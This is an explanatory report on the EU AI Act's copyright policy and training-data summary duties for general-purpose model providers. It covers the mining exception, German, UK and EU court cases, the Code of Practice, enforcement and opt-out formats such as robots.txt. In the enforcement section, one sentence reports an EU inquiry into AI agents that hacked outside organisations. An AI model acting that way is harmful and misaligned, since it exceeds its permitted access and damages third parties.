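# Copyright and training-data duties for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

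## What the AI Act requires and how the duties were made

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. Authors' groups, press publishers and the European Parliament think this is too little. AI developers, industry bodies and the US government oppose anything stricter, while open-knowledge groups welcome the transparency but oppose wider copyright control.

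General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. As a rule of thumb, under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market, even if that provider is based outside the EU.

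### Why training involves copying

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text and adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) after each prediction. Before training can start, the developer needs the texts on its own machines. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloads them. The developer stores the pages, strips out menus and advertisements, removes duplicates and converts the remaining text into numeric codes. During training, computers load those codes into memory in batches, often more than once.

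Nearly every one of these steps makes a copy, and EU law defines copying broadly. Article 2 of the 2001 InfoSoc Directive gives authors and certain other owners the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit reproduction, "temporary or permanent", "in whole or in part". The right applies even if nobody reads the copy. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, concludes that training a large language model involves reproducing the works used. An Advocate General's opinions advise the EU Court of Justice but do not bind it, though on this point he is describing what developers' computers plainly do. It is harder to determine whether the finished model also contains a copy.

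Copyright does not cover the facts or ideas a model learns from a work, but a developer who copies the work for training needs permission unless a legal exception applies.

### The exception and the two duties

The most relevant exception is the one for text and data mining in Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. The Directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends or correlations. Anyone, including a commercial company, may rely on Article 4 if the works are "lawfully accessible" and the rightsholder (the owner of the copyright or a related right) has not "expressly reserved" their use "in an appropriate manner". This reservation is the opt-out, and the Directive gives machine-readable means as the example for content on the public web. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural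 heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it.

If a news site's articles are free to read and its publisher has not opted out, a company may copy them for mining without permission or payment, and may keep the copies as long as the mining requires. Once the publisher adds a valid opt-out, the company needs a licence to make new copies. A novel taken from a pirate library would fail the lawful-access condition whether or not its author had opted out. This assumes that training a generative model counts as mining, which the Court of Justice has yet to decide.

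Article 4 therefore leaves it to rightsholders to opt out. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Lisbon Council policy brief that Meta paid for, defends this arrangement but rejects the usual talk of balance. Biga argues that every rule divides gains and losses between AI companies and rightsholders, and that none maximises the gains of both. He thinks the opt-out gives up some economic growth to let creators keep control, and he concedes that it works only if everyone can tell when a reservation is valid. One can accept his description of the trade-off and still want a different rule, as most creators' organisations do.

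The AI Act leaves the Directive unchanged and adds two duties, quoted here from the European Commission's official online text, *Article 53*. The first is the copyright policy. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to "put in place a policy to comply with" EU law on copyright and related rights, such as those of performers and record labels. In particular, the policy must "identify and comply with" opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The second is the training-data summary. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the material they trained the model on, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

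Neither duty creates a new copyright. The right to stop copying, the exception to it and the remedies for infringement all still come from the directives and from national law. The Act adds a regulator. If a provider crawls a site in defiance of a valid opt-out, the publisher can sue it for infringement in a national court, exactly as before; if the provider never had a policy for spotting opt-outs, the AI Office can pursue it as well. The two can come apart. A provider with a sound policy may still infringe in a particular case, and recital 108 of the Act says that the AI Office should check compliance without assessing training data work by work. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law; they guide its reading but do not bind by themselves.)

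The two laws are nonetheless closely linked. Recital 105, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) restates it, requires providers to get authorisation before mining works whose owners have opted out. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help rightsholders judge what types of content a provider used and how far the provider met the conditions for lawful mining. Under Recital 106, any provider selling in the EU should follow the copyright policy wherever the training took place, so that companies gain nothing by training under laxer law abroad. This goes further than the Directive, and how much legal force it has is disputed.

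### From the 2021 proposal to the 2025 template

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained neither duty. It sorted AI systems by use, with heavy obligations for uses such as recruitment or credit scoring, and a model without a fixed purpose had no obvious place in it. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states added some provisions on "general purpose AI systems" to their negotiating position, but none on copyright.

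ChatGPT brought the creative sector into the negotiations. In April 2023, forty-two German associations and unions of authors and performers called on the EU to tighten the draft. Some members of the European Parliament wanted to ban the use of copyrighted material in training, but Reuters reported that month that they had dropped the proposal in exchange for transparency. Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 required providers of generative "foundation models", as general-purpose models were then called, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyright-protected training data.

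This was the first copyright duty in any version of the Act, and it would have been difficult to carry out because copyright arises without registration. A provider would have had to work out which of several billion web pages were protected before it could summarise them. Within weeks, executives of more than 150 European firms, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. Companies objected mostly to the model rules as a whole.

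The most serious threat to these duties came in November 2023, near the end of the talks between Parliament and the member states, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a technical description of each model and would at first face no sanctions, and the law would regulate applications instead. France and Germany each had a national start-up in mind, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly for the same approach. The paper was not mainly about copyright, but Parliament's copyright clause was in the article on foundation models and would have lost its binding force with the rest of that article.

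The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules and divided them into two tiers. Basic duties, including those on copyright, apply to every general-purpose model, and extra safety duties apply to the most powerful ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The compromise was stricter than Parliament's text in adding the copyright policy and reaching beyond generative models, but looser in letting providers summarise training content in general without identifying the protected works. It also kept a smaller role for codes of practice, which the three governments had preferred. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, and those who do not sign one must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

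Later drafting tightened the wording somewhat. Algolia's *Article 52c*, an undated copy of an earlier version of the article, refers to a policy "to respect Union copyright law". The final text replaces "respect" with "comply" and adds related rights, which press publishers, record labels and performers hold. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the member states approved it in May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

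The law was fixed by then, but it was still unclear how much a policy or a summary had to contain, so lobbying shifted to the documents that would settle this. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice in consultation with about a thousand participants and missed their deadline of May 2025. Calls for delay grew as August approached. In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asked for a pause, as did CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include the large American technology companies. In early July, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, requested a two-year "clock-stop" covering the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A group of start-up founders and investors made a similar appeal. All of them complained that firms could not prepare for rules whose details were still missing. They were right that details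 were missing, since the Code was two months late.

The Commission refused, and published the Code of Practice, including a chapter on copyright, on 10 July 2025 (European Parliament, 2026). The template followed two weeks later. Neither document changed Article 53, but rightsholders thought the template loosened its requirements, because it requires providers to name the web domains they crawled most, but not individual works. At the end of July, about forty European organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the whole package, saying it failed to deliver what the Act had promised them.

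### Why open-source models are not exempt

Open-source developers won a partial exemption in Article 53(2). They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, but the copyright and training-data duties still apply. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. A research-only licence does not qualify, according to the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Models with systemic risk are excluded, however open they are.

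The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training-data summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that providers of free and open-source models must also publish the summary. Recital 104 gives the reason. The documentation duties exist to help others understand the model, and publishing the model already does much of that, but it does not give rightsholders the information they need. The weights are billions of numbers, and a novelist who downloads them has no reliable way to find out whether her books were in the training set or whether the developer respected her opt-out. A full exemption would also have let large companies easily avoid both duties, since several of them release their weights anyway.

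Compliance is a burden for a small open-source project, which has no legal department and may have assembled its data from other people's collections. The Act only partly addresses this, by providing simplified ways of complying for small and medium-sized firms. It does not apply to models used solely for scientific research and development.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024), have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so no summary is due yet for many of the models that provoked the original dispute.

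The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure is higher for providers with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion.

The "digital omnibus" on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026, a year after the calls for a pause. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for systems inside regulated products, to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It did not change the two copyright duties. The European Commission's online edition of the Act, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, labels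 passages that the omnibus added or amended, and Article 53 has no such label.

The AI Office has begun enforcement with the mildest step available to it. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission chose companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. So many companies met this description a year after the duties took effect that it suggests duties without a penalty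 had prompted few of them to act.

A company that ignores such a request can expect a second one, then a fine for failing to reply. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool. The Greek copyright body OPI notes that individuals and legal entities can use it, so a publisher can now report a missing summary directly. By early December 2026, no fine or formal proceeding over either copyright duty had become public. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, but that inquiry concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations, not training data.

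## Whether EU copyright law allows AI training, in Europe and abroad

A developer that trains a model in Europe on the open web depends on the text and data mining exception, because it cannot ask the owner of every page for permission. If the exception does not cover generative models, most unlicensed training in the EU infringes copyright, even when the owners have not opted out.

### Does training count as mining?

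Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, defends the wider reading in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025). He argues that training meets each part of the Directive's definition of mining because it is automated, analyses text in digital form, and generates information, which the model holds in its weights and uses to produce new text. The definition lists patterns, trends and correlations only as examples of such information. Recital 18 also mentions the development of new applications and technologies, and Hacker counts generative AI among them.

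The AI Act supplies another argument that Article 4 covers AI training. It requires the copyright policy to cover opt-outs, which only matter where the exception would otherwise apply. Recital 105 adds that developers may use text and data mining extensively when they build general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states evidently believed in 2024 that Article 4 covered at least part of the process. But they were not amending the Directive, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) notes that the AI Act's definitions have no express bearing on EU intellectual property law. A sceptic can also read the recital's reference to mining as covering the collection and sorting of data but not the training that follows.

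Opponents often start with the legislators' purpose. The Commission proposed the Directive in 2016, when mining typically meant something like searching thousands of medical papers for links between a gene and a disease. Hacker concedes that the legislators were probably not thinking of transformers, the 2017 design behind today's language models. But the date of the text does not settle much, because courts regularly apply old laws to new technology and these legislators chose the words "any automated analytical technique".

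The law professor Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober raised a more technical objection in a 2024 study for Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of German authors' and performers' associations. They argue that mining extracts information from works, whereas generative training also takes in the expression that copyright protects. A language model learns to write by predicting the next word, so it needs a journalist's phrasing, while a program that counts how often newspapers mention inflation does not. Their description of training is fair, but the Directive's definition does not separate patterns in facts from patterns in language, so a court would have to read that distinction into it.

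The remaining objection is about competition. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), an article in the copyright journal IIC, argues that the exception cannot cover generative uses because of the three-step test. Under this test, which limits every copyright exception in the EU, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. The article argues that AI outputs that replace the original works harm their normal exploitation.

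A publisher of travel guides could lose readers to a chatbot trained on its books. That loss would be real, but it would come from the chatbot's answers rather than the training itself, and much of their content is fact that any rival guide could also use. The publisher can also opt out and sell a licence instead, but if it cannot make its opt-out work, it loses the licensing market too. Hacker accepts that outputs can replace the works behind them, but he wants legislators to address this through payment and leave the exception as it is.

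### What the German courts have decided

The best-known ruling on the exception concerned one photograph. LAION, a German non-profit, built a free dataset of almost six billion links to online images, each with a text description, and developers used it to train image generators. In 2021, LAION downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website so that its software could check whether the description matched the image. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading, and Kneschke sued over the copy.

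The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It relied on Article 3 of the Directive, the exception for scientific research, because LAION was not working for profit and gave the dataset away. Rightsholders cannot opt out of Article 3, so the agency's terms made no difference. Although they did not have to decide the point, the judges added that Article 4 probably also covered building training datasets, citing the AI Act in support. In December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected his appeal and held that LAION could rely on Article 4 as well, because the agency's opt-out was not in a valid form. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

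This is somewhat reassuring for commercial developers, but LAION used the copy at issue only to compare a picture with a caption, not to train a model.

GEMA v OpenAI concerned finished models. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, complained that ChatGPT could recite well-known lyrics in reply to simple requests, without searching the web. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I ruled that OpenAI's models had unlawfully used lyrics by nine German authors, as Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026) reports. The judges concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that this was a reproduction even though the text is spread across numeric weights. They accepted that Article 4 can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble and analyse a training set. But they held that the exception does not protect memorised copies, because retaining a whole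 lyric goes beyond extracting information from it. They also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion in Getty Images v Stability AI. It held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs used in training. Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, treats the two rulings as divergent. Some of the divergence may come from the evidence and the law, since the Munich judges saw lyrics that the models had reproduced almost word for word, while the London judge applied a British statute that does not bind courts in the EU.

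### The opinion in Like Company v Google

None of these judgments binds courts in other member states. A ruling by the Court of Justice would bind them, and Like Company v Google is the first case on generative AI to reach that court.

Like Company runs Hungarian news websites funded by advertising. In July 2023, one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. Gemini's summary mentioned a 25-metre pool and critics with environmental concerns, neither of which was in the article. Like Company sued under the press publishers' right, which Article 15 of the Directive gives publishers over the online use of their publications. It told the Court that it was not claiming copyright in the articles.

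The Budapest Regional Court referred four questions, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Like Company argued that the Article 4 exception did not apply because the training caused economic harm and did not serve scientific research. The research argument is weak because Article 4 has no research condition. Google replied that Gemini does not store or retrieve copies of articles but generates new text from probabilities.

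In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the Court to declare the training questions inadmissible. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), he reasoned that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

If the Court adopts the second reason, press publishers in general will be able to oppose training only through the copyright in their articles, which they may first have to acquire from the journalists. That reason also fits awkwardly with Article 4, which lists the press publishers' right among the rights it limits. The legislators apparently thought that some mining could infringe that right.

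Szpunar still discusses training for completeness, but warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. He concludes from the wording, context and purpose of Article 4 that it generally covers training. According to Cornelißen's summary in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar's limits are that developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, may not circumvent technical protection, and must respect valid opt-outs.

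Szpunar also finds that training passes the three-step test, but his reasoning here is easier to challenge. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) lists the economic premises in the opinion. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. He also states that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs and that copyright does not protect against competition as such. Schrepel counts 34 premises about the market across the whole opinion, 18 of them without a source, though he does not think this makes them wrong. Still, two of the test's three steps depend on economic harm, and judges will find few measurements of its size.

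Szpunar is stricter about chatbots that retrieve press articles to answer users' questions. He regards this as an online use, so the press publishers' right applies. The right protects an article's form of expression but not its facts. A chatbot can infringe it by bypassing a barrier such as a paywall, or by reusing the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. The provider is liable if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take adequate measures against it. Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers consent to such use by leaving their articles openly accessible. According to Rijo, however, Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary meets the test for infringement, so Like Company could lose its case even if his view of the law prevails.

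Szpunar believes that these rules leave publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need news to answer questions about it. Schrepel disagrees, noting, as Szpunar does, that Google's crawlers collect pages for both its search engine and its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results, while Google can turn to another newspaper.

After the opinion, a Google spokesperson told AFP that Szpunar had recognised that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information. He did, but the Court may not rule on that question. AFP's *IA* (2026) says the judgment should come within about six months of the opinion and that the Court usually follows its Advocates General. If it follows Szpunar on admissibility, it will not answer the training questions. National judges could then find his remarks on Article 4 persuasive but would not have to follow them,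 and the scope of the exception would stay unsettled until another national court referred a case, which could take years.

A narrow judgment would still have merits. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged the Court to be cautious. Nobody has shown that the defendant trained on the claimant's articles, so the case is a poor basis for deciding how the whole industry may train.

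### Models trained outside Europe

Even a clear ruling on Article 4 might not apply to models that companies train in the United States or China. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that takes place there. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) examines the tension between this principle and recital 106, under which the copyright policy should also cover mining abroad.

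Suppose a French newspaper has put a valid opt-out on its website. An American company copies the newspaper's articles onto servers in Virginia, trains a model there and offers it in France.

Copyright law gives the newspaper little help with the training. A French court can apply French copyright, but that law covers copying in France, and the company made its copies in Virginia. Those copies fall under American law, which has no equivalent of the European opt-out. Developers there can also invoke fair use, a general defence that two lower US courts had accepted for AI training by July 2025, as Hacker noted. The newspaper would have a better claim if some of the copying happened on a server in France, but an outsider will struggle to prove that. In the London case, Getty abandoned its claim over training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained its model in the United Kingdom.

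The newspaper has more legal arguments once the company brings the model to France. If the chatbot reproduces the newspaper's articles, its answers may infringe French copyright. On the Munich court's reasoning, a model that has memorised articles also contains copies of them, and the company makes new copies when it installs the model on French servers. Neither argument helps with articles that the model has learned from but cannot reproduce, which are probably the great majority.

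Under the AI Act, the company is a provider and needs a copyright policy. If recital 106 sets the standard, that policy must cover crawlers in Virginia, and the company should have left the newspaper out of its training data. The Commission could fine the company and order it to change its practice. The newspaper would get no damages or licence fee from this enforcement, though it could prompt an investigation by filing a complaint.

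Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) quotes the recital's justification, "to ensure a level playing field". Without a rule that covers training abroad, a developer in Paris would have to remove the articles of a newspaper that had opted out, while an American competitor could sell a model in Paris that was trained on them. The French developer would have a reason to move its training abroad, and the opt-out would restrict only the companies that stayed.

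The objection is that a recital cannot create a duty. The policy is meant to secure compliance with EU copyright law, which does not apply to copying in Virginia, so on this reading the company breaks no rule that its policy has to cover. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that a recital cannot justify a reading that contradicts the articles of a law. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), Quintais believes recital 106 creates more confusion than clarity.

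Article 53 can be read more broadly, because it also requires the policy to identify and comply with opt-outs that rightsholders have expressed under Article 4(3). The French newspaper has expressed one, wherever the crawler's servers are. It is not unusual for the EU to make sales in Europe conditional on how a product was made abroad. Its 2023 deforestation law, for example, bars coffee and timber from recently cleared land even if the clearing was legal locally. Such a condition only determines which products a company may sell in France, so it does not extend French copyright to Virginia. But the legislators put the deforestation rule in binding articles and left the reach of the copyright policy to a recital, so a company that the Commission fined solely for ignoring opt-outs abroad would have a serious argument in court.

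The training-data summary avoids this problem. A provider has to describe the content it used whether or not copying it was lawful, so it doesn't matter where the model was trained.

Szpunar discusses whether EU copyright can protect against training carried out abroad in a part of his opinion that he considers hypothetical, and the Court's press release contains no conclusion on it. At the hearing, Google had argued that Hungarian law might apply to Gemini's answers but could not reach training in another country. Szpunar worried some observers by suggesting that the Court might have to assess the whole chain of acts together, which could have drawn foreign training into a European case. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz (2026) objected that training and answering are different acts, and that an answer built from a live web search may have nothing to do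 with the training data. In his opinion, however, Szpunar analyses training and answers separately. He concludes that applying the press publishers' right to the answers is compatible with territoriality.

### Pressure from Washington

Many of the companies that recital 106 affects are American, and the US government has opposed the EU's AI rules since early 2025. Copyright has rarely been its main complaint. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In April Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. President Trump addressed copyright directly when he presented his AI Action Plan that July. He said nobody could run a successful AI programme if they had to pay for every article or book a model learned from, and that China did not do so.

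The administration then turned to trade threats. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to looser EU digital rules. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral AI among the possible targets. These threats were mostly about digital taxes and the EU's laws on large online platforms, but they made any dispute with an American technology company riskier for the EU.

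American pressure has not changed either copyright duty, and the Commission published the Code despite the letter from the US Mission. The omnibus did postpone the rules on high-risk systems, but Europeans had asked for a delay too, so American pressure is at most part of the explanation. It could still make the Commission hesitate to fine an American provider, especially over training that took place in the United States. The lack of fines so far is weak evidence of hesitation, because the Commission has had the power to impose them for only a few months.

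## How opt-outs work and what a copyright policy must do

Article 53 requires providers to comply with opt-outs but does not specify what form an opt-out must take or how hard a provider must look for one. The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice is more detailed but applies only to the companies that signed it.

### The Code's five copyright measures

EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures in the Code, five of them in the copyright chapter. Under Measure 1.1 of the final text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories describe their copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it within the company. The Code encourages them to publish a summary but does not require it.

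Earlier drafts of the Code included a commitment to be publicly transparent about the copyright policy, but the third draft dropped it, according to *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a commentary by COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for the public domain. The group rightly regrets this, since a publisher cannot hold a company to a policy it has never seen. But COMMUNIA is wrong that the final Code abandoned every commitment to public disclosure. Under Measure 1.3, signatories commit to publish information about their crawlers and their handling of opt-outs, and to notify rightsholders automatically when that information changes. In the third draft, publication was only an example of how they might provide this information.

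Under Measure 1.2, which covers lawful access, signatories' crawlers may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale. Peukert and Castets-Renard's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required only "reasonable efforts" to exclude piracy sites, but William Fry, an Irish law firm, notes that signatories must now exclude them. Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, objects to the "commercial scale" condition and asks whether a pirate site will count if it is missing from the official lists. If no court or authority has recognised the site, the Code does not require crawlers to avoid it, although copying from it could still break copyright law.

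Measure 1.3 covers opt-outs. Signatories' crawlers must follow robots.txt, a text file that specifies which pages of a site crawlers may visit. They must also comply with any other machine-readable protocol that a European or international standards body has adopted, or that is state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in talks organised at EU level.

The third draft required only "best efforts" on these other protocols. The chair of the drafting group argued that robots.txt was the only international standard, so the Code could not require more for the others. COMMUNIA and rightsholders opposed this, and the final text has the firmer wording they wanted. But they gained less than this wording suggests, because AI developers take part in the talks and can withhold their agreement.

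Rightsholders lost more protection on data collected by third parties. Many developers train on ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. The third draft would have required signatories to take reasonable steps to find out whether the collector's crawlers had followed robots.txt. All categories of stakeholders criticised this proposal, according to COMMUNIA, and the experts deleted it. The final Code includes only a reminder that copyright law still applies to such data. A signatory whose own crawlers comply with Measure 1.3 can therefore buy or download a dataset from a collector that did not follow robots.txt without breaching the measure.

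Measure 1.4 requires signatories to install "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For open-source models, whose licences cannot contain such a prohibition, a warning in the documentation is enough. Freshfields, another law firm, says this warning was new in the final draft.

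The third draft had called for reasonable efforts to stop the model itself from memorising works to the point of repeatedly producing infringing copies. The experts dropped this because memorisation is a technical term without a legal definition. Four months later, the Munich court nonetheless treated memorised lyrics as copies. By that reasoning, a company could satisfy Measure 1.4 by filtering its chatbot's answers well and still infringe copyright through the lyrics in its model's weights.

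Finally, Measure 1.5 requires signatories to give rightsholders a contact point and a complaints procedure. The third draft let companies refuse complaints that were unfounded or excessive, but set no standard for handling the others. The final text requires signatories to handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. A complainant who gets an unhelpful answer has no appeal under the Code and must go to the AI Office or a court.

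Paul Weiss, an American law firm, concludes that the drafting reduced the burden on developers by replacing prescriptive duties with principles. William Fry thinks a voluntary promise is turning into something close to regulation. The drafters weakened or dropped the duties to publish a policy and check other people's datasets, but tightened the duties on a company's own crawlers. The changes did not satisfy most creators' organisations. In March 2025 a coalition of them had said that no code at all would be better than the third draft, and the final version did not change their minds.

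### Who signed and who refused

By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No large Chinese developer was among them. Anthropic said the Code would advance transparency, safety and accountability. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the company would sign in the hope of giving Europeans access to good AI tools, but warned that departures from EU copyright law could slow the development of models in Europe.

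Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, but he did not identify a copyright measure as the problem. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions clear over-reach.

Measure 1.4 is the best example for the claim that the Code goes beyond the Act, because Article 53 mentions opt-outs but not outputs. However, the article requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law as a whole, which also covers infringing outputs. The claim is harder to defend for the commitment to follow robots.txt, since the Act expressly requires providers to respect opt-outs.

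Meta and xAI must now prove that their copyright policies are adequate without relying on the Code of Practice, which William Fry considers far from simple. The European Commission confirmed in its 2026 reply to Parliament that the AI Office supervises all providers, whether or not they signed the code.

### What counts as machine-readable

The Directive does not define "machine-readable". The term could cover any text on a web page, including a sentence in the terms of use that forbids data mining. It could also be limited to a standard code in a known place, which a crawler can act on without interpreting anything.

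The choice between these readings affects a large part of the web. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits training data, examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. Terms of service restricted crawling for about 45% of it, while robots.txt fully blocked about 5%. It seems that many website owners had stated their objection only in their terms of service.

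German judges have considered both readings in the dispute over Robert Kneschke's photograph. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court leaned towards accepting the stock agency's terms of use as an opt-out, though it did not have to decide the point. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) describes this as a relatively broad interpretation that includes declarations in natural language. On appeal, the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court held that the terms were not machine-readable by the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copy. The same terms might be a valid opt-out today, because language models can now interpret legal prose. The result is defensible, but it makes the validity of an opt-out depend on when the work was copied, which a rightsholder usually does not know.

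DPG Media and other Dutch publishers sued HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service, arguing that they had opted out through robots.txt. Their files named particular AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, but not HowardsHome's. In October 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that the publishers had not reserved their rights against HowardsHome. A publisher that lists crawlers individually is therefore not protected against any it leaves out.

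According to Cornelißen's summary, Advocate General Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common means of opting out, along with Google-Extended, a name that sites can put in robots.txt to keep their pages out of Gemini's training. He thinks even terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them, though he considers uniform standards ideal.

This is close to the Hamburg appeal court's approach and raises the same problem of proof. A court would have to establish what crawlers could reliably interpret at a given time, and the companies that run them would hold the best evidence. Szpunar also makes these remarks while discussing training, an issue he advises the Court to leave aside. The Court may get another opportunity to address it, since Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) lists two more Hungarian cases on generative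 AI pending there.

### Why no single format is enough

A robots.txt file sits at a fixed address on each website, and nearly every serious crawler is built to look for it. A site can turn away OpenAI's training crawler with one line naming GPTBot and a second listing the pages it may not visit. The format is free, simple and about thirty years old. However, its designers meant it to manage traffic, and a Google employee made the same point in October 2026. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the standard covers crawling and not the later use of content. Blocking a crawler refuses every use of what it collects, and if the same crawler also serves a search engine, the site may disappear from the search results.

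A robots.txt file also applies only to the website that hosts it. A songwriter whose lyrics appear on fan sites cannot edit those sites' files. COMMUNIA considers the format especially unsuitable for music and video because these works mostly reach the public through other companies' platforms.

Terms of service have the same limitation and are harder to process. A developer that crawls billions of pages would have to find each site's terms, interpret them in dozens of languages, and decide whether a ban on "automated access" was meant to cover AI, even though it was obviously not meant to cover search engines. Language models make this feasible, but mistakes would be common.

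The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets a publisher reserve its mining rights explicitly by setting a value of 1. The publisher can also add a link to its licensing terms. This information can go in a file on the publisher's server, in the HTTP header sent with each page, or in the page's own code. Unlike robots.txt, TDMRep was designed for copyright, and a publisher can use it without blocking crawlers. But relatively few sites use it, and a copy posted elsewhere usually loses the reservation.

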